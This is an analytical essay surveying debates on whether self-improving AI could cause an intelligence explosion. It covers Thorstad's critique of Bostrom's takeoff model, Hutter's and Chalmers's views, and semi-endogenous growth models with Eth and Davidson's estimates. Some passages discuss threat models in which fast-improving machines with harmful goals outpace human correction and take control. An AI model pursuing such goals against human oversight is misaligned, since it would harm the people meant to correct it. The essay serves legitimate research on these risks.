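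Chalmers is more inclined to think that people on both sides would notice. Insiders could probably compare themselves with some process that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. Even an explosion in a fixed amount of matter would probably affect the world outside. Outsiders could also judge the results of a process they couldn't follow. People can often check a proof they could never have found, and a long series of correct proofs and working machines would be good evidence of great intelligence. Hutter's puzzle is hardest to answer if the insiders stop communicating, but outsiders might already have enough evidence by then.

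Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed, even if the insiders improve their algorithms. This claim bears directly on later models of self-improvement, but he gives little argument for it, and people who expect a software intelligence explosion reject it.

### Computing power and what it buys

Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence makes sense, but argues that it grows more slowly than the things that produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Few people would say they had. Thorstad asks anyone who does to explain what "intelligence" means here, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportionate increase in design ability.

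Thorstad also cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of five tasks: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each, the computing power used had grown exponentially, while performance had improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, he argues, exponential growth in intelligence would require its inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

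The transistor example is effective against anyone who equates intelligence with hardware, but less so against Good, whose argument depends on machines improving their own designs and not on their number of transistors. The survey is the more serious challenge because it measures what computers can do. But its results for chess and Go depend on the Elo scale, so they have the same weakness as Felten's comparison with chess. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength.

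If there are no draws, a difference of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The table compares the original version of a hypothetical chess program that gains 40 points a year with each later version.

| Years | Elo points gained | Odds of beating the original | Wins per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 909 |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 990 |
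| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 999 |

All three columns describe the same programs, but the rating rises steadily, the odds double about every three years, and the number of wins shows sharply diminishing returns, with 409 extra wins in the first decade and 9 in the third.

This removes the support that chess and Go seemed to give Thorstad, but it doesn't support his opponents either. They would have to show that the exponential scale is the one that matters for designing machines, and a thousandfold improvement in the odds at chess is clearly not a thousandfold improvement in design ability. The point about Elo also doesn't automatically apply to proteins, weather and oil, where people use other scales that would each have to be examined separately. Ord said in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin that self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, and he isn't using the point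 about Elo to defend one.

The same uncertainty affects forecasts about current AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, greater spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount of capability, capability grows linearly. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. They think either is possible, as is anything in between.

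One way to avoid the dispute is to ask about dates instead of growth rates. For example, we can ask how long after machines first match the best human chip designers they will produce a design that no human team could have produced. The answer doesn't depend on the scale we use for intelligence. A growth rate matters to Good's argument only if it helps us predict such dates, and above all how soon each machine could build the next.

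Some claims about growth also remain true when the scale changes. Taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but if a quantity has a mathematical singularity, reaching infinity at a finite date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date. A change of scale preserves the singularity only if both scales can rise without limit, and some natural measures of ability have a maximum.

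### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and the AI researcher Shane Legg turned this definition into a score between 0 and 1, roughly an agent's average performance on every task a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but real machines could in principle approach it.

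Hutter uses chess to show that we can easily make intelligence appear to explode by changing the scale, even when the original scale has a maximum that seems to rule out an explosion. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence I of 1, and programs improve steadily until they reach 1 on a certain date. If we measure them by 1/(1 − I) instead, a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. The new score goes to infinity on the date that play becomes perfect. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible here, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.99.

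Engineers use a measure that behaves in this way, the mean time between failures, which is how long a system runs, on average, before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in every hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in every thousand. If reliability reaches 100%, the mean time between failures becomes infinite. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it is not paradoxical. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this infinity to the one in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations at the edge of a black hole. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates and not from anything infinite at that place.

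This matters for the time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a system fails half the time. A system with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, because the ten hours refer to how long the task takes a person.

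If a system has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, its time horizon is about six and a half hours. If the chance falls to 1%, the horizon rises to about 69 hours, and at 0.1% it is about 693 hours. If the chance falls to zero, the horizon is infinite.

Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. But an infinite horizon would show only that a system could do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, whatever their length. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power. He also doubts that longer horizons alone would make each generation of AI much quicker to build, because a horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can handle, not how fast it works.

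Growth in time horizons shouldn't be dismissed as an illusion of measurement, because small gains in reliability can have large effects. If a research project has a hundred steps and each has a 1% chance of ruining it, the project succeeds only 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 0.1% raises the project's success rate to 90%. Each step's success rate rises only from 99% to 99.9%, but that could determine whether a machine can do research without supervision. Hutter similarly argues that among agents close to the maximum of his own score, a tiny advantage might decide which of them wins. He doubts that humans are already near the top of the scale, though he can't rule it out.

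### Intelligence and the choice of goals

Whether an explosion would be dangerous also depends on what we mean by intelligence. Many arguments that it would be dangerous combine the claim that machines will become superintelligent with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. If both are true, a machine could be vastly more capable than we are and still pursue something worthless or harmful.

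Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the claim about superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis rely on different notions of intelligence. The claim about superintelligence is about general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether our goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence may never surpass us in general intelligence, and a machine with general intelligence could question a worthless goal. Müller and Cannon conclude that we can't combine the claims to show that superintelligence threatens our existence, though they accept that badly designed instrumental AI could do great damage.

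One reply is that instrumental intelligence can also be very general. Hutter's definition takes an agent's goals as given, yet it covers every task that a computer could set, including scientific research and the design of new machines. An explosion needs only a self-amplifying ability such as machine design, and Chalmers's argument does not require a system with that ability to choose its own goals well.

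A machine that can question a goal may still keep it, just as a person can understand the case against cruelty and remain cruel. Thorstad mentions that greater intelligence might improve moral reasoning, which would count against the orthogonality thesis only if the machine also had suitable moral motivation.

Müller and Cannon could reply that open-ended work requires people to revise their goals constantly, so a machine that couldn't do this would be worse at research than we are. But a scientist who drops an unpromising project usually does so to serve a deeper aim, such as curing a disease. A machine could likewise revise its projects while keeping a harmful final goal. To defend their argument, Müller and Cannon would need to show that research at the highest level also requires the ability to revise final goals, and that a machine with this ability would use it to choose better ones.

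## Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff and Thorstad's objections

The faster a machine with harmful goals improves, the less time people would have to correct it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine that reaches the human level will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years, not decades. He accepts that this has no precedent, so he argues from the factors that determine how fast a machine improves. Thorstad replies that this argument is far too weak to support such a large claim.

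### Design effort and recalcitrance

Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence. O is optimisation power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom says the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities. But it shows that a takeoff can be fast even if improvement keeps getting harder, provided that effort grows quickly enough.

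Bostrom expects the effort put into improving an AI system to grow in two phases. At first it comes from the project's engineers and from researchers elsewhere. As the system begins to look promising, people work harder on it, hire more staff and buy more computing power. The second phase begins at what he calls the crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than all outside contributors combined. From then on, any gain in the system's capability also increases the effort going into its improvement.

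Recalcitrance depends on what people are trying to improve. Bostrom thinks it is high for human intelligence, since better diets mainly help people with deficiencies, and high for organisations, which improve by perhaps a couple of percent a year. But he gives five reasons why it might be low for machines near the human level.

| Reason | Why the next improvements might be easy |
|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Once the first emulation works, programmers can add neurons, simplify the model or scan more talented people |
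| A single missing insight | If one idea has been holding AI back, finding it could take a system from below the human level to far above it |
| More content | A machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding, but enormously faster, could master the Library of Congress in weeks |
| More hardware | The same program can run faster, or in more copies, on additional computers |
| A shift to general reasoning | A system's general reasoning could improve unnoticed while its specialised methods still gave better answers, and then overtake them |

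Bostrom also cites Yudkowsky's suggestion that we exaggerate the distance between a foolish person and Einstein because we compare minds only with other human minds. On a wider scale the two are close, so a machine might go from one level to the other in about a month. Chess is a counterexample, since Greenblatt's program beat Dreyfus, an amateur, in the 1960s, but no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. However, human programmers did all the design work in those thirty years, so we can't infer from chess how long the same progress would take after the crossover.

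### The 18-month example

Bostrom illustrates the feedback with a calculation. He assumes that outside effort is constant and that the system's capacity, I, still doubles every 18 months. This requires recalcitrance, the effort needed for each extra unit of capacity, to fall as 1/I.

Let us measure effort so that the outside world supplies 1 unit, and assume, as Bostrom does, that the system's own effort equals its capacity I. The crossover is then at I = 1. Before it, capacity grows according to dI/dt = kI, where k = ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 a month. After it, the system's effort is added to the outside effort:

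dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

Bostrom writes the right-hand side as (c + I)I, where c is the outside effort. This is the same equation in different units, with the crossover at I = c. He leaves out the system's own contribution until the crossover and then adds it all at once, which is artificial but has no effect on the times after that point. The time in months from the crossover to any later level is:

t = (18/ln 2) × ln(2I/(1 + I))

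As I grows without limit, 2I/(1 + I) approaches 2, so t approaches 18. The second column of the table gives the results. The third column assumes that recalcitrance is constant instead of falling, starting from the same level and rate of growth. The equation is then dI/dt = k(1 + I), with solution I = 2 × 2^(t/18) − 1.

| Rise since the crossover | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I | Recalcitrance stays constant |
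|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Tenfold | 15.5 months | 3.7 years |
| Hundredfold | 17.7 months | 8.5 years |
| Thousandfold | 17.97 months | 13.5 years |
| Infinite | 18 months | Never |

These figures match Bostrom's, except that he puts the thousandfold rise at 17.9 months, when his equation gives a rise of only about 260-fold. The whole process is a moderate takeoff on his scale, but the last part is very fast. Capacity goes from a hundredfold to a thousandfold increase in a week, and the curve reaches infinity 19 hours later. Bostrom expects physical limits to stop the growth before then.

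If recalcitrance is constant, the system's capability soon grows almost exactly exponentially, doubling every 18 months. The difference between a year and a half and more than thirteen years therefore comes entirely from assuming that improvement gets easier in proportion to what the system can already do.

Bostrom's equation also assumes that the system uses every gain immediately. Real projects release one version after another, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that with a fixed generation time, the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. If each version takes a month to design the next and doesn't improve in the meantime, the thousandfold rise takes 23 months. If each version takes a year, the rise takes five years. Both figures still assume that recalcitrance falls.

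### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad objects that the claim that growth would continue at anything like this speed is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that the claim has a low prior probability, meaning that we should think it unlikely before considering the particular arguments for it. It is therefore not enough to show that such growth is physically possible or to tell a plausible story about it.

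Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises a 1% probability to about 9%, and evidence that is 99 times as likely raises it to 50%. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on how low the prior should be, and he doesn't give a number.

The growth rate alone isn't a sufficient objection to Bostrom's example. A thousandfold improvement in 18 months would be astonishing in any field where people do the research, but the researchers in his example are programs, which their owners can copy and speed up. There has been no completed case of research by such programs, fast or slow. That lack of precedent is a reason to be uncertain about the speed, as well as a reason to expect it to be low.

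The prior should also depend on how much someone claims. "Capacity will rise a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover" must be less probable than "progress will be faster after the crossover than before it", because the first claim includes the second. The burden of proof Thorstad demands is therefore heavy for Bostrom's worked example and much lighter for the claim that progress will accelerate.

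Some of Thorstad's critics think history makes rapid growth unsurprising. A commenter on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the article points to research suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, and does not find it extraordinary to suppose that this pattern will roughly continue. In a May 2024 discussion below another summary (Harris 2024), Thorstad wrote that the fastest growth ever sustained was exponential, and that the economy had merely moved from slower modes of growth to faster ones. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this sounds very much like acceleration. Greenblatt is right about the long run, but the agricultural and industrial revolutions each took decades at least, so they offer little support for a change that takes months.

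Another commenter on Harris's summary, RobertM, asked what evidence Thorstad would accept short of an intelligence explosion already under way. One answer is measurements of how quickly AI research gets harder, and of whether AI systems that do the research speed it up enough to more than offset the added difficulty. These measurements could raise or lower the probability of an explosion well before anyone saw one.

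Thorstad's statements about the probability vary in strength. The abstract of his 2022 working paper calls the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published article calls them "undersupported". If they are only undersupported, we lack good reason to believe them, but they might still be true. The published article also says, however, that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". But according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the median AI researcher in a large survey gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Such answers are weak evidence about what will happen, but they show that the question is controversial.

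### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, but later ones are deeper and warier, so each takes longer. He reports that most social scientists who study innovation think nearly all research eventually gets harder in this way.

He gives three examples. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while the growth of crop yields slowed by 15%, so each dollar bought about half as much growth. The third example, semiconductors, is closest to AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research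 productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years only because companies did eighteen times as much research.

AI systems that do research might escape part of this problem. Human research slows down partly because scientists need longer and longer to master existing knowledge, and machines should be better at that. Thorstad grants this but argues that research slows down mainly because the easy discoveries have already been made, which leaves only hard ones for any researcher, human or machine.

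This is a good reason to expect research productivity to fall, but progress won't necessarily slow, because its speed also depends on how much research people or machines do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that economy-wide research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015. That growth allowed technology to keep improving steadily while ideas became harder to find.

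The semiconductor figures show what could happen if the workforce grew much faster. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling took on average 14% more research than the one before. If the designers were programs running on the chips, each doubling of capacity would also double the number of designers. If factories could keep up, each doubling would then require 14% more work from twice as many workers, so it would take 43% less time. If the first took two years, the second would take about 14 months and the third about eight. Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years, even though research productivity would fall throughout.

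The same calculation for the whole economy gives the opposite result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses rounded growth rates of 4% a year for research effort and 1.25% for productivity. At those rates, each doubling of productivity takes about nine times as much research as the last. If the research workforce only doubled each time, progress would keep slowing, with each doubling of productivity taking about four and a half times as long as the one before.

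Researchers also duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. But past researchers duplicated work too, which partly offsets this effect. After allowing for duplication, the difficulty of finding new ideas rose more slowly than the raw figures suggest. With the adjustment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, each doubling in the semiconductor example would still take 34% less time than the last.

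Thorstad has been less careful about this on his blog than in his article. In a post quoted below Kruus's summary, he wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace will steadily slow even if AI systems do all the research. A commenter replied that this is wrong because the amount of research could grow faster than its difficulty, and the semiconductor example shows that the commenter is right. The commenter added that the article avoids the mistake.

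The article correctly says that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but a growing workforce compounds as well. After ten doublings in the semiconductor example, each further doubling would take nearly four times as much research as at the start, but there would be about a thousand times as many researchers to do it.

Jaime Sevilla made a similar point in the discussion below Harris's summary, citing a model by Erdil and Besiroglu in which growth is hyperbolic despite strong diminishing returns. Thorstad replied that "of course" diminishing returns are not decisive, since anyone can overcome them by assuming more growth elsewhere. They are one of his five reasons for doubt, and he wants a strong argument that something will outweigh them. (The others include bottlenecks and physical constraints.)

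Thorstad and his critics, then, largely agree on the logic. Later models quantify the difficulty of finding ideas. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, a software intelligence explosion occurs only if AI progress increases research capacity enough to more than offset the growing difficulty. Whether AI research is more like semiconductors or the economy as a whole is an empirical question.

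### Do Bostrom's reasons support the conclusion?

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's evidence into three groups. He accepts that emulation, extra content and extra hardware could each produce a burst of improvement, but thinks Bostrom reads too much into them, since nothing suggests the bursts would last long enough to produce superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, makes a similar criticism. It describes the gains from untapped hardware and content as one-off and says developers have probably already used them up.

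This was a good prediction about content. Bostrom's example needs a machine that reaches roughly the human level before it has read much, but developers trained their systems on enormous quantities of text from the start, and this made the systems capable. Hardware has also turned out less favourable to a fast takeoff than it might have. Bostrom observed that a program running on a personal computer could be scaled up thousands of times for a million dollars, whereas one that already needed a supercomputer could not. The leading systems are much closer to the second case. But training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained a human-level system could still run a great many copies at once.

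Thorstad asks too much if he wants each of these reasons to account for sustained growth all the way to superintelligence. A burst could matter by carrying a system past the crossover, after which the system would do most of the work of improving itself. But a burst achieves little if recalcitrance is constant afterwards, as the table of takeoff times shows. A sudden tenfold gain at the crossover would save 3.7 years, and the rest of the thousandfold rise would still take almost ten years.

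Thorstad thinks Bostrom's appeals to a single missing insight and a shift to general reasoning restate the hope that an explosion will happen. He is right about the insight. Bostrom gives no evidence for it, and accounts from people in the field count against it. One of Harris's commenters, calebp, reports hearing from people at AI companies that many different ideas improve algorithms and that the work is mostly testing them. calebp was arguing that no single bottleneck would stop progress, but if progress comes from many small improvements, it is also less likely that one idea is holding everything back.

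The shift to general reasoning deserves more credit, because Bostrom describes how it would work. Suppose a system's general reasoning starts at zero and improves by one point a month, while its specialised methods stay at fifty points. Observers who see only the system's best answers would notice no progress for fifty months, and then steady progress. A takeoff could therefore begin without warning, but the shift would not make the rest of it faster, because general reasoning would still improve by only one point a month.

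The last group contains only Bostrom's example of doubling every 18 months, which he says would be roughly in line with Moore's law combined with progress in software. Thorstad replies that companies did not achieve those doublings with constant effort, and that intelligence has not grown as fast as hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's own model would not produce even exponential growth.

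Thorstad's point about effort weakens Bostrom's argument much less than he thinks. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed to add one more *unit*, whereas Bloom's eighteenfold figure is for the effort needed for one more *doubling*. As chips improve, each doubling adds more units. Over 43 years, capacity rose about three millionfold and research effort eighteenfold, so the effort per added unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. This fall is slightly slower than the one in Bostrom's example. If we put it into his example and change nothing else, the curve reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18.

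The point about intelligence is more serious. If intelligence rose by the same amount every year while research effort rose eighteenfold, then recalcitrance also rose eighteenfold, and the example no longer produces Bostrom's curve. The example therefore depends on whether I (intelligence) is closer to a measure of hardware or to the scores on which Thorstad says computers have improved only linearly.

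Bostrom says that the thousandfold rise would produce *speed* superintelligence, meaning a machine that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A thousand times the computing power could plausibly achieve that. Read this way, the example, like Chalmers's fallback argument, is about an explosion in the amount of thinking, not its quality.

Bostrom also called the example an illustration and said many other trajectories were possible. Refuting it would leave his general point about feedback intact. Without the example, however, his book gives five reasons why recalcitrance might be low for a while, but no reason why it should keep falling over a thousandfold rise.

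### How much growth is enough?

Thorstad argues against the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that this will result in a fundamental break in history. He treats hyperbolic growth as the usual model of this growth. In Bostrom's example, capacity grows about a hundredfold a year on average.

Many people who expect dramatic change argue for growth much slower than a hundredfold a year. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical article, notes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. Thorstad lists Chalmers among the defenders of the hypothesis, but Chalmers allowed decades for the step to superintelligence, which could mean growth of only 17% a year. In the discussion of Harris's summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested using "singularity" to mean the economy growing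 more than tenfold within a decade, or about 26% a year. These are growth rates of different things, so we can't compare them exactly. But even if Thorstad is right that a hundredfold a year is wildly optimistic, that casts little doubt on 17% or 26%.

One of Kruus's readers asked why growth has to be "sustained", when a few days of explosive growth might be enough. The answer was that a short period of acceleration leads to something like the growth of the world's population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own future. It is unclear whether that requires a thousandfold rise. A machine ten times as capable as its designers might be enough, and in the table such a machine arrives within four years of the crossover even if recalcitrance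 never falls.

Sevilla also argued that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace most workers and the economy can use its output to make more AI workers. Thorstad answered that his article is about a technological singularity and that he would leave the economic one to economists, most of whom consider it a fringe view. Matthew Barnett objected that the two can't be cleanly separated, since economists think technological innovation is the main cause of long-run growth. Harris defended Thorstad, arguing that an economy could grow explosively because machines did all the work that people do now, but that it would take a further argument to show that those machines could overpower us.

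Harris is right that the economic claim doesn't establish the claim about intelligence, but for many purposes it may not have to. The commenter who criticised Thorstad's blog post thinks the best arguments are about how much research machines could do, however clever they are. Enough research would produce new technology, including better machines, at a speed people might struggle to follow.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend a weak version of the hypothesis in *Rebooting the singularity*. Thorstad sharply criticized such versions in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He said that everyone used to agree that the singularity involved accelerating growth, citing the definition in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, and that people now use the word "weak" to back away from what they said. He considers a weaker hypothesis "just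 an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion.

Thorstad's objection to Bostrom and Solomonoff has merit, because they did describe hyperbolic growth, and proving a milder claim would not vindicate theirs. But if the milder claim is true and nearly as worrying, it matters little whether its supporters once made a stronger one.

Thorstad is more generous in his article. He commends attempts to argue that AI is dangerous without assuming a singularity, but says that people who make this argument have more to prove. If machines improve slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so it is harder to show that one system could take control. It is also harder to show that less powerful machines could destroy humanity, or that people must act now if the danger is further off.

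In the interview, Thorstad acknowledged that researchers at Epoch AI and people connected with the funder Open Philanthropy had built models whose results contradict his conclusion. He said he had seen such models less often than attempts to weaken the claim.

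## What growth models say about self-improving AI

Most of the models that contradict Thorstad's conclusion borrow an equation from economics. But people have written equations for a singularity since at least 1960, and the older ones help show which assumptions make growth explode.

### Sandberg's survey and Solomonoff's model

Sandberg surveyed about a dozen models, which differ mainly in what feeds back into what. The table gives seven of them.

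| Model | What drives growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear takeover | Machine intelligence rises steadily and passes through the narrow human range | Steady growth that looks like a sudden jump |
| Logistic growth | Knowledge helps people find more knowledge, until little is left to discover | An S-shaped curve |
| Michael Kremer's population model | More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people | Infinite at a finite date |
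| Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns | Knowledge and a separately growing supply of computing power produce more knowledge | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |
| Moravec's model | Computers add to knowledge, which makes computers faster | Infinite at a finite date |
| Hanson's model of machine workers | Machines become cheap enough to replace people, and factories make them faster than people can raise children | Exponential, with the economy doubling in months |
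| City growth | Larger cities innovate more per person | Infinite at a finite date, unless resources run out first |

Hanson's model produces very fast growth without self-improvement, since it doesn't assume that technology advances faster as the economy grows. Kurzweil's equations stay finite only because computing power grows on a fixed schedule. Sandberg points out that if knowledge also increased the supply of computing power, Kurzweil's equations would reach infinity at a finite date too.

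Most of the explosive models have increasing returns, which means that r is above 1 in the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the level of technology. Sandberg considers it his most solid finding that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth in the long run, but this can take centuries. If technology starts out growing at 2% a year and r is 1.1, it reaches infinity after 500 years. A thousandfold rise takes about 250 years, compared with almost 350 at a steady 2%.

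Economists have often ruled out explosive growth in advance. Sandberg quotes Hakenes and Irmen, who accept a model of knowledge as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg objects that a model can describe the near future well even if it fails later. He is also wary of looking for a singularity in historical data, because people who expect one are more likely to fit a curve that has one. Gerald Hawkins, for example, used five data points to predict that fundamental shifts in human thought would come faster and faster until 2053.

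Of the older models, Solomonoff's is probably the closest to those researchers use now. Its simplest version is the speed explosion, in which successive doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on. In his own equations, the research community consists of a fixed number of people plus a growing number of machines, which a constant budget pays for. The larger the community, the faster it doubles the computing power that a dollar buys.

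Suppose human researchers alone would double the number of machines a dollar buys every four years, and that the machines join the research. If the budget at first buys enough machines each year to match the human researchers, the model's research community becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. A 99% cut in spending therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

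Solomonoff left out diminishing returns. In his equations, a community of a given size takes the same time to double computing power no matter how many doublings came before. Yudkowsky made returns the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much more thinking a machine gets back when it reinvests its thinking in improving how it thinks, and whether that amount grows or shrinks as it repeats the process. Sandberg's survey had already found a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

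### The model now in use

Most recent work starts from the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = kLᵃA^(1 − b)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent a, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If a is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 68% more. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, each doubling of technology reduces the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by 29%.

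With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. AI changes this because better software can increase the supply of researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it supplies per unit of computing power. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, C, then L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation and absorbing the constant Cᵃ into k gives:

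dA/dt = kA^(1 + a − b)

Progress accelerates if a is greater than b, because the additional researchers more than offset the greater difficulty. If a equals b, growth is exponential. Bostrom's equation describes the same feedback, with recalcitrance in place of b.

Suppose that a is 0.75 and b is 0.5. Then dA/dt = kA^1.25, and if A starts at 1, the solution is A = (1 − kt/4)^−4, which goes to infinity at t = 4/k. If instead a is 0.5 and b is 0.75, then dA/dt = kA^0.75, and the solution is A = (1 + kt/4)^4, which grows forever but is finite at every date. In the table, k is 1 per year, so efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it about every eight months.

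| Years | a = 0.75, b = 0.5 | a = b | a = 0.5, b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 256 | 20 | 9.4 |
| 4 | Infinite | 55 | 16 |
| Time to a thousandfold rise | 3.3 years | 6.9 years | 18.5 years |

When a is 0.75 and b is 0.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. When a is 0.5 and b is 0.75, each doubling takes 19% more time. The results in the two cases are similar after one year but very different after four.

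Papers on this subject use the letter r for different quantities. In dA/dt = kAʳ, r is the whole exponent, 1 + a − b. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. In Jones's model, that number is a/b. Both quantities are above 1 exactly when progress accelerates, but their values can differ. If a is 0.75 and b is 0.5, the exponent is 1.25 and a/b is 1.5. We call a/b the return to research.

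Because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, not in intelligence. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But he agrees that nobody has produced a model of an actual intelligence explosion, so Sandberg's complaint still stands.

### Eth and Davidson's estimates

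Eth and Davidson explain the model with a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers than the last because ideas get harder to find. If each takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and efficiency goes to infinity after eight months.

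We can estimate the return in a real field by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests a return of about 4. The other figures in the table come from the research group Epoch AI.

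| Field | Estimated return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Testing whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, the one most relevant to modern AI, had a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its preliminary work on language models suggested a return at least as high. Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these estimates leave out. Fine-tuning a trained model and making it run faster might double the return, and so might improvements that give AI new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for existing ones. After these adjustments, their best guess was about 1 to 4.

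They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and progress might be slower on fixed hardware. The final range depends at least as much on judgement as on data, because each adjustment is a rough guess large enough to change the answer. Halving the return for image recognition, for instance, lowers it from 1.4 to 0.7.

Suppose that efficiency takes a month to double when AI first takes over all the research. Eth and Davidson think a month or two is a reasonable rough estimate, compared with about six months in 2025, because companies could run an enormous number of AI researchers. If the return is 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If the return is 3, they take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and efficiency would become infinite on day 81 if there were no physical limits.

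Even with a return of 0.7, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this very roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in AI from software, hardware and spending combined. The improvement would start from systems that could already do all AI research, so it could be dangerous even if progress then slowed.

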